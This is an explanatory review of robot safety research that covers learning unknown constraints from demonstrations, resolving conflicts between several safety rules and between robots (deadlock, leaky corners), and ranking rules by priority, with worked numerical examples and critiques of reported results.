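Inverse constraint learning usually trains its policies by trial and error, so the robot may violate the unknown constraint while learning it. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this by using only recorded, safe demonstrations. In their main setting, the algorithm is given the reward and learns the constraint and a model of how the robot moves.

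One is that the demonstrator stops short of a better reward. Suppose the reward for being at position x is −(x − 5)², so that the best place is x = 5, but the demonstrator stops at x = 3. At the best permitted position, the slopes of the reward r and the constraint c must balance:

r′(x) = λc′(x), with λ ≥ 0 and λc(x) = 0

Here c(x) ≤ 0 means x is allowed. At x = 3, the slope of the reward is 4. If the constraint has the form c(x) = x − b, its slope is 1, so λ must be 4. Since λ isn't zero, c(3) must be zero, so the limit b is 3. If the demonstrator had stopped at x = 5, the slope of the reward would have been zero, with no sign of a limit. The equations for a moving robot need further terms for its dynamics, but the principle is the same.

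The other kind of evidence comes from runs that the robot never has to carry out. The algorithm uses the learned model to generate runs that are similar to a demonstration but would have earned more reward. It treats these runs as probably forbidden, because otherwise the demonstrator should have chosen them.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method learns more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods that learn from recorded data. Those earlier methods also need recordings of policies that may have broken the rule. But the new method depends heavily on the given reward being complete. If the reward counts only walking distance and the person avoids the carpet because they dislike it, the direct route across the carpet scores higher than the route they took, so the algorithm will wrongly learn that crossing the carpet is forbidden.

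*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns a safe policy directly from demonstrations and a given task reward, without first inferring the constraint. It also trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a state comes from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the policy receives mostly the task reward. It can still enter unfamiliar states, but there it receives mostly a penalty of log p, which is −0.7 for p = 0.5 and −4.6 for p = 0.01. The algorithm also discourages the policy from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar state in the demonstrations.

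People used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each of the four simulated tasks, and never violated the safety rule. The table shows the average reward and average safety cost per run. VICRL is a competing method that infers an explicit constraint.

| Task | No safety | SafeQIL | VICRL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | reward 27.5, cost 49 | reward 5.3, cost 34 | reward 21.9, cost 63 | reward 11.4, cost 0 |
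| Circle between boundaries | reward 58.8, cost 392 | reward 27.1, cost 29 | reward 26.3, cost 5 | reward 24.3, cost 0 |
| Press buttons | reward 19.5, cost 299 | reward −3.8, cost 70 | reward −14.1, cost 35 | reward 14.1, cost 0 |
| Push a box | reward 1.5, cost 245 | reward −0.6, cost 57 | reward −9.1, cost 56 | reward 7.5, cost 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with ignoring safety, but it was still far from safe. The people who provided the demonstrations also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. In the button and box tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative, so much of its safety came from failing to do the task. It is also unclear how much each component contributes. Without the limit on the value of unfamiliar states, the average safety cost on the first task was slightly lower (29 instead of 34), although it varied more between the three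 training runs. The demonstrations are free of violations, but SafeQIL also learns from its own attempts, so a physical robot could break the rule during training.

### Rules with missing numbers

A designer sometimes knows what kind of rule applies but not the numbers in it. For example, a robot may always have to stay between two boundaries whose positions nobody has measured. In temporal logic, the rule would be "always not (x < a or x > b)", with a and b unknown.

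Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, learn the missing numbers together with the policy. The designer supplies the reward, the form of the rule and 20 example runs, half of them labelled safe and half unsafe. The method consists of two nested optimisations. The outer one searches for numbers that make the rule agree with the labels, by minimising

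½ (share of safe runs that the rule rejects + share of unsafe runs that it accepts)

If the rule rejects one of ten safe runs and accepts two of ten unsafe ones, the error is ½ (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the error from the numbers tried so far and uses it to decide what to try next.

The inner optimisation trains a policy to earn reward under the current rule, using a multiplier to penalise violations. The robot then carries out 50 runs with the new policy, an expert labels each one as safe or unsafe, and the outer search starts again with these examples added. The process ends when enough of the new runs are safe. This is full co-learning because the policy is trained under the rule and its mistakes then help to correct that rule.

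Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to drive in a circle between two boundaries. In the second, it had to reach goals among eight round hazards whose positions (16 coordinates in total) were unknown. In the third, a two-legged runner had to stay below an unknown speed limit. The table gives the reward and the number of violations per run at the end of training.

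| Task | No rule | True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | reward 111, 390 violations | reward 55, 1.4 violations | reward 57, 8.4 violations |
| Hazards | reward 28, 49 violations | reward 12, 4.9 violations | reward 17, 24 violations |
| Speed limit | reward 10,371, 958 violations | reward 2,676, 1.7 violations | reward 2,115, 0.6 violations |

The learned rules prevented most violations in the first and third tasks but only about half in the second. According to the paper's text, violations fell to zero in two of the three tasks, but its figures show some violations in all three.

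Errors in the learned values explain some of the remaining violations. In the circle task, the true boundaries were at −1.20 and 1.00, but the learned ones were at −0.93 and 1.06, so the rule was too strict at the lower boundary and too loose at the upper one. In the second task, one hazard had a radius of 0.4, but its learned position was 0.6 away from the true one, so the rule classified the centre of the real hazard as safe.

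The learned speed limit was 3.35 instead of 3.21, yet the rule classified every labelled run correctly, so no run in the data can have had a top speed between the two values. As with the carpet, more than one rule fitted the data. A cautious designer could choose the strictest rule that fits, but its misclassification error is no lower than that of the others.

The method also needs many labels. On average, the three tasks took 9, 17 and 6 rounds, or 450, 850 and 300 labelled runs. In these experiments, a program assigned the labels by checking the true rule, so they contained no human mistakes. Training stopped once 90% of the new runs were safe, or 75% in the hazard task, which would be far too low for most physical robots. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

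### Learning the task when the safety rule is known

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025), the designer supplies the safety rule and a model of the robot and its surroundings, including the cost of each action. The algorithm learns the task and the user's preferences from demonstrations.

The algorithm represents the task as an automaton, a diagram whose states record which parts of the task are done and whose arrows show the events that lead from one state to another. For example, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral. Its automaton has four states: nothing visited, only the wreck visited, only the fish visited, and both visited. Each arrow has a probability based on how often the demonstrators took it. The probability of a run is the product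 of the probabilities of the arrows it follows, and the algorithm treats more probable runs as preferred.

#### Merging without losing the safety rule

The algorithm first arranges the demonstrations in a tree that branches wherever two of them differ. It then merges points from which the demonstrations continue similarly. Merging lets the automaton accept runs that nobody demonstrated, but too much merging removes important distinctions.

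In one test, a robot had to reach a charging station without crossing lava. If it had been in water, it also had to dry off before charging. When the algorithm merged aggressively, the automaton it learned from five demonstrations required the robot to reach the charger but omitted the rules about lava and drying off.

Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by labelling each point of the tree with the status of the safety rule, such as "wet" or "dry". The algorithm may merge two points only if their labels match. They prove that the resulting automaton never accepts a run that violates the rule, however many points the algorithm merges. The proof assumes that all demonstrations obey the rule, and it covers only the rule the designer wrote down.

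An alternative is to learn the automaton freely and remove the unsafe runs afterwards. This is just as safe, but it changes the probabilities of the runs that remain. In the charging example, the average error in these probabilities was about 22 times as large as with the labels.

Even with the safety rule, the algorithm can still overfit to a few examples. With less aggressive merging, the same five demonstrations produced an automaton that required the robot to reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the mat, because every demonstrator who used the mat happened to do so. Inverse constraint learning can make a similar mistake by forbidding a corner that no demonstrator visited.

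#### Preference against cost

The runs that the user prefers may have a high cost for the robot, so Watanabe and colleagues calculate the whole range of possible compromises. Each compromise pairs the robot's cost with a preference penalty, the negative log of the run's probability, and lower is better for both. The surroundings can change while the robot works, so the algorithm looks for pairs that the robot can guarantee whatever changes occur.

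In one example, the surroundings can change in two ways. After one change, the robot can finish with a (cost, penalty) pair of (5, 5). After the other, it can choose between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Before it knows which change will happen, it has to allow for the worse value of each number, so it can guarantee either (5, 10) or (10, 5). The algorithm repeats this calculation backwards from the end of the task to the start. The result is a Pareto front, the set of guarantees in which neither number can be lowered without raising the other.

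For the underwater robot with moving fish, one strategy guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference penalty of at most 40.7. Another raised the energy limit to 59 but lowered the penalty limit to 20.0. In 1,000 simulated runs in which the surroundings moved randomly, the robot always completed the task within the guaranteed limits. For a car that had to reach a charger without hitting a pedestrian, the guarantees ranged from a cost of 12 with a penalty of 15.4 to a cost of 47 with a penalty of 5.2.

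They also applied the method to a robot arm that poured cocktails next to a person who could borrow its bottles. The robot learned from three demonstrations to pour two liquors in either order and then a third. In one strategy, it moved a bottle to a more convenient place in case the person later borrowed another one.

Finding the compromises was slow, taking about 18 minutes for the underwater task and 8 minutes for the cocktail task, even though the surroundings were simple. The number of compromises is also uncertain, because the paper gives six for the underwater task and eight for the car in its text, but one and five in a table.

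The preference penalty mixes what the demonstrators liked with how long they took, a side effect that users may not want. Suppose that, at each step, the robot has a 0.15 probability of reaching the wreck, a 0.05 probability of reaching the fish and a 0.8 probability of reaching neither. Going to the wreck first is then three times as likely as going to the fish first, which lowers the penalty by 1.1. But each uneventful step adds 0.22, so five extra steps through open water cancel that reduction.

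The method still separates rules from preferences more clearly than methods that have to infer the difference. When the researchers moved the fish onto the robot's route to the wreck, the robot visited the fish first, although the demonstrators had preferred the wreck. It would not have crossed coral to save time, because the designer had explicitly forbidden it.

### Asking which run was better

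People who can't write down a reward or demonstrate a task on a four-legged robot can often say which of two runs they prefer. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used such comparisons to tune a controller based on barrier functions. The designer supplies the barrier function and the controller's structure, and the comparisons determine the controller's settings. The researchers tested the approach in simulation and on hardware, using a four-legged robot that relied on its own perception of its surroundings.

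A common way to learn from comparisons is to give each group of settings an unknown score s and assume that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the person chooses A about 73% of the time. The algorithm estimates the scores from the answers and then picks new settings to try. For instance, one run might use α(h) = h and a second might use α(h) = 5h, which makes the robot slow down later than in the first. If the person prefers the second run, the algorithm next tries settings similar to that run's. Cosner and colleagues also consider safety when choosing which settings to try.

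Comparisons suit the settings that affect how cautiously a robot moves within its safe set, because there is often no single correct value. They are less suitable for deciding how large the safe set should be. A person who watches a robot pass 5 cm from a table may prefer that run because it was faster, without knowing that the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by 10 cm. If the settings include the margin for such errors, the designer needs to set a minimum margin before collecting comparisons.

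## What happens with several safety rules or several robots?

A robot arm has to stay within its joint limits and clear of the shelf beside it, and each nearby robot adds another rule about keeping a distance. These rules can conflict with one another as well as with the task.

A robot that can stop instantly always has a permitted action among fixed obstacles, because standing still doesn't reduce its margin under any safety rule. A robot that keeps rolling or flying may have no permitted action. Slack in the progress condition doesn't help when several barrier conditions contradict one another. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, give a condition that rules out such contradictions.

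### Safe in pairs, unsafe together

Suppose three carts share a straight track and must stay at least 1 m apart. Each can brake or accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The middle cart is standing still, and the other two are approaching it from either side at 2 m/s, each 2.8 m away.

Any two of the carts could stay safe if the third weren't there. If the left cart brakes while the middle one moves right, they never come closer than 1.8 m, and the same holds for the right cart if the middle one moves left. But the two outer carts each need 2 m to stop, which would leave them 1.6 m apart, and the middle cart needs 2 m between them, 1 m on each side. The carts will therefore break at least one rule whatever they do. When both pairwise rules become urgent, one requires the middle cart to accelerate to the right and the other to the left.

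Engineers call such a state, which lies in the safe set of every pair but outside the safe set of the whole group, a leaky corner. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with simulated air taxis, which can't stop in the air and need about 31 s for a half-turn. One taxi met two others approaching from about 1.3 km ahead, one on each side. Every pair started in its safe set, and the filters kept the taxis apart when only two were flying. When all three flew, some came closer than the safety distance, although each was trying to avoid the others.

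In principle, engineers could calculate the safe set for the whole group. But the grid calculation becomes impractical with three taxis, which together have nine variables. It took less than an hour for two taxis, which together have five.

### Training robots to stay out of crowds

Choi and colleagues instead train the robots to avoid states where rules might conflict, and leave the remaining close encounters to a filter. They argue that a robot can cope with one close neighbour because the two can cooperate, but that all the others must be far enough away to avoid the robot whatever it does.

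This leads to a conflict range, the distance beyond which a robot can stay safe even if the other behaves as badly as possible. For small drones that must stay 0.5 m apart, Choi and colleagues set it to 1 m, which seems too short for their definition. Two drones flying at each other at their normal 0.5 m/s can barely stop in time from 1 m if both brake. At their top speed of 1 m/s, they can't stop in time even if they cooperate. The range is therefore useful as a training signal, but it isn't a proven safety boundary.

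All the robots use the same policy, which learns in two stages:

1. For the first half of training, the robots learn only the task, with no filter and no penalty.
2. The filter is then switched on. The required distance starts at zero and gradually increases to its final value, and the conflict range grows with it. A penalty applies whenever a robot has more than one neighbour within the range.

Each approaching neighbour within range adds to the penalty the distance it is inside the range, multiplied by its distance from the robot and its closing speed. With a range of 1 m, two neighbours that approach from 0.8 m at 0.5 m/s each add 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, for a total of 0.16. If one of them leaves the range, the penalty drops to zero, because a single close neighbour is acceptable. The filter starts gradually because a strict one at the beginning would keep the robots from exploring.

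In use, each robot calculates a barrier value for every neighbour it can see and corrects its action only for the most urgent one. If two robots are each other's most urgent neighbour, both solve the same optimisation problem for both actions, and each carries out its own part. The filter therefore never has to satisfy two contradictory rules, but it guarantees safety only for isolated pairs.

#### Drones and air taxis

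Choi and colleagues trained policies with four simulated drones and tested them with eight. With their method, every drone reached its goal and no two came too close. Drones were too close together in 9.1% of the recorded data with a method that learns its own barrier function, and in 8.8% with a method that uses a hand-designed one. The comparison somewhat favours Choi and colleagues' method because it had an exact model of the drones' motion, which the method with the learned barrier function lacked.

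In a hardware test, three drones had to fly through two shared waypoints before landing. They took 12.95 s after training with the new method and 25.29 s after training without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, so the drone missed the waypoint and had to come back to it. Choi and colleagues report only one time for each policy, and the difference was much smaller in their simulation of the same course, where the drones took 16.9 s with the new method and 19.1 s after training without any safety measures. Training with the filter but without the penalty gave 16.1 s, so the filter accounts for most of the improvement on this course.

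The penalty made more difference for air taxis. The table gives averages over 25 simulated runs for eight taxis merging into one corridor and sixteen taxis in two crossing corridors. A near-collision is a recorded moment when two taxis are closer than the safety distance.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
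| No safety measures | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both cases, but at the crossing it was hardly safer than training without safety measures, and near-collisions still happened. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for encounters between more than two vehicles. They also simulated movement only in the horizontal plane.

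### Why robots get stuck face to face

Robots avoid such crashes if they can stop, but they may then block one another. Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a line, each with a goal on that line beyond the other's starting point. Each robot's task controller pulls it straight ahead and its filter pushes it straight back, so neither robot is ever commanded to move sideways. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that the robots always stop at the required distance from each other, short of their goals.

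Making one robot more aggressive doesn't help. Once both filters are active, the barrier conditions alone determine the speeds. If D is the distance between the robots, D_s the required distance and α(h) = ah, then

D² − D_s² shrinks in proportion to e^(−at)

If a = 1 per second and the required distance is 1 m, two robots that are 2 m apart when both filters become active will be 1.01 m apart five seconds later.

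This deadlock requires perfect symmetry. When Grover and colleagues tested two wheeled robots, they had to stage the deadlock because sensor noise made exact alignment difficult. But three robots that had to swap sides across a triangle did get stuck.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests why three robots are worse than two. A robot facing one other robot can slide sideways, so a small offset grows until the two pass. In a tight triangle, each robot has two neighbours, 30° to either side of the direction to the centre, and its filter prevents it from approaching either. If its goal lies between those two directions, no permitted movement brings it closer to the goal, so it stands still. After a small nudge, the goal is still within this range, and the robots close up again.

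Grover and colleagues likewise warn that a random nudge may free the robots only briefly, since the controller that caused the deadlock takes over again. A nudge can also push robots too close together. Their solution detects the deadlock, rotates the robots around one another at the required distance until they have swapped places, then lets them drive to their goals. They proved that this works for two robots and tested it on two and three. Larger groups can get stuck in many more arrangements. Their formula gives at least two million for ten robots, counting arrangements as different when different robots are next to each other.

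### Agreeing on a side or an order

Recent methods try to break the tie before the robots get stuck. Aircraft have a similar problem, although they can't stop. If two aircraft keep turning the same way to get past each other, they may fly side by side for a long time without either getting through. Two aircraft meeting head-on can solve this by both passing on their own right or both on their own left.

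Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution*, give each aircraft a number y that is positive if it favours the right and negative if it favours the left. With the constants set to 1, the two numbers change according to

y₁′ = −y₁ + A tanh(y₁ + y₂) and y₂′ = −y₂ + A tanh(y₁ + y₂)

The attention A increases when the safety filter is active and the direction to the other aircraft stops changing, a sign that neither is getting past. If the aircraft favour opposite sides equally, the tanh term is zero and both preferences fade. If they slightly favour the same side, their shared preference y changes at a rate of about (2A − 1)y, so it fades when A is below 0.5 and grows when A is above it. With A = 1, a preference of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in 4.6 s. Tiny differences caused by noise are therefore enough for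 the aircraft to agree on a side.

The preference changes only the heading that the aircraft proposes, which the safety filter can still override. The aircraft don't communicate, so each estimates the other's preference from its heading. In 200 simulated encounters chosen to provoke blocking, no aircraft became blocked or came too close to the other, and flying time fell by an average of 19.7%. The mathematical analysis assumes that each aircraft knows the other's preference exactly, and it covers only two aircraft at a time.

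*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) presents a method for robots to agree on which goes first. Each robot stays on its path and changes only its speed. It estimates when it and each neighbour will occupy the stretch where their paths come too close. If the two periods overlap, the robot that would arrive first speeds up, the other slows down, or both. This increases the difference in arrival times, which strengthens the decision, so even a tiny initial difference can settle the order.

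For example, suppose two robots are 10 m from a right-angled crossing, both moving at 1 m/s, and must stay 1 m apart. The contested stretch runs from 1 m before the crossing to 1 m after it. If one robot speeds up to 1.1 m/s and the other slows to 0.9 m/s, the faster one leaves the stretch after 10 s, exactly when the slower one enters it.

At a crossing angle of 30°, the contested stretch is twice as long, and for robots meeting head-on it extends indefinitely. Changing speed can't resolve a head-on encounter, so it still requires a new path. But the paths of the three robots in the triangle cross at its centre, so those robots could take turns if they adjusted their speeds early enough.

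Sinhmar and colleagues derive conditions on sensing range, reaction time and motor limits under which a group of any finite size settles on an order. They claim this rules out both deadlock and livelock (where robots keep adjusting without making progress). They also report large simulations and hardware experiments.

### Which rule should give way?

When no action satisfies every rule, the controller needs a way to choose which rule to break. Suppose a car is approaching a parked vehicle. The car must move left at 1 m/s or more to avoid the vehicle, but at no more than 0.5 m/s to stay in its lane.

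One solution is to give each safety rule its own slack variable and penalise the square of each violation. Another is to rank the rules. The controller then corrects the command for the more important rule last, so that this correction stands. The table shows the results, assuming the penalties are large enough that the size of the correction hardly matters.

| Method | Speed to the left | Lane rule missed by | Obstacle rule missed by |
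|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, equal weights | 0.75 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Slack, obstacle weighted 9 times as much | 0.95 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Obstacle ranked higher | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| Lane ranked higher | 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0.5 m/s |

With equal weights, the car breaks both rules. A larger weight on the obstacle rule reduces that rule's violation but never quite removes it. Ranking the rules instead of weighting them removes it completely, provided the car can carry out the command.

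A complete ranking also forces the designer to rank even rules that are equally important, such as staying clear of three similar pillars. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) instead uses a partial order, in which the designer ranks one rule above another only when it clearly matters more. Three unranked pillars can be handled in six sequences. The network proposes a command for each sequence, corrects it rule by rule, and then selects one result or mixes them. It learns from an expert's commands which sequences work best. It also learns how early each rule should take effect, so the policy and its safety layer adapt to each other, but the designer's partial order stays fixed.

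#### A joint limit and a forbidden region

Wong and colleagues tested PoSafeNet on a simulated two-link arm. The tip of the arm had to follow a path without entering a forbidden region, and the angle between the links had to stay within limits. The joint limits took priority over avoiding the region. The demonstrations avoided the region but were made without regard to the joint limits, so imitation alone would not have taught the arm both rules.

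The table gives the worst results over 100 runs with random disturbances, and the average tracking error. A negative margin means the tip entered the forbidden region. BarrierNet is an earlier network that enforces all the rules in a single optimisation.

| Method | Smallest margin to the region | Largest joint-limit violation | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | −12.0 | 0.20 | 0.0096 |
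| BarrierNet without slack | −9.6 | 0.25 | 0.0133 |
| BarrierNet with slack | −4.1 | 0 | 0.0121 |
| PoSafeNet, one sequence | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0104 |
| PoSafeNet, mixture | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0091 |

With slack, BarrierNet respected the joint limits but broke the lower-priority rule by letting the tip enter the forbidden region. PoSafeNet obeyed both rules in every run, so BarrierNet's violation was probably unnecessary, and the experiment doesn't show what PoSafeNet does when the two rules can't both be met.

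A simulated driving test shows more clearly that the order matters. With obstacle avoidance ranked above lane keeping, the car completed every run without a collision. When Wong and colleagues reversed the order, it stayed in its lane but crashed in 59% of runs. Learning the sequence helped less consistently. The car spent 32% of the time outside its lane with a fixed sequence, 20% with a learned mixture, and 37% when the network selected a single sequence. In the last case, however, it strayed less far.

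The guarantee also has limits. Rules can remain unranked only if correcting the command for one never breaks another. A robot between two pillars may violate this condition because one rule pushes it left and the other pushes it right. The designer would then have to rank the rules. The corrections also ignore motor limits. Ranking the middle cart's rules would determine which neighbour it hits, but couldn't prevent a violation. Wong and colleagues say that the driving test may not meet their conditions, so its safety record is only empirical.

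### Who sets the order

In PoSafeNet, the designer sets the priority order of the rules, and Wong and colleagues leave learning that order from data to future work. Demonstrations show which rule matters more only when two rules conflict. If every road in the data is clear, drivers can stay in lane and avoid obstacles at the same time, so their driving doesn't show which rule should take priority. An algorithm might also rank a rule too low because people often break it when doing so is harmless, for example by drifting over a lane line on an empty road.

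The right order of safety rules can depend on details the rules leave out. Ranking the joint limits above the forbidden region makes sense if the region contains a crate, but if it contains someone's hand, damaging the arm may be better. A robot that learned the order only from examples with crates would protect its joints in both cases, so a designer would have to set the rule about people separately.

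With several robots, the orders also have to be compatible. If two robots at a doorway have both learned to let others go first, they both wait, and if both have learned to go first, their safety filters stop them in the doorway. Giving every robot the same order therefore determines which one goes first only if the order depends on something that differs between them, such as their expected arrival times.
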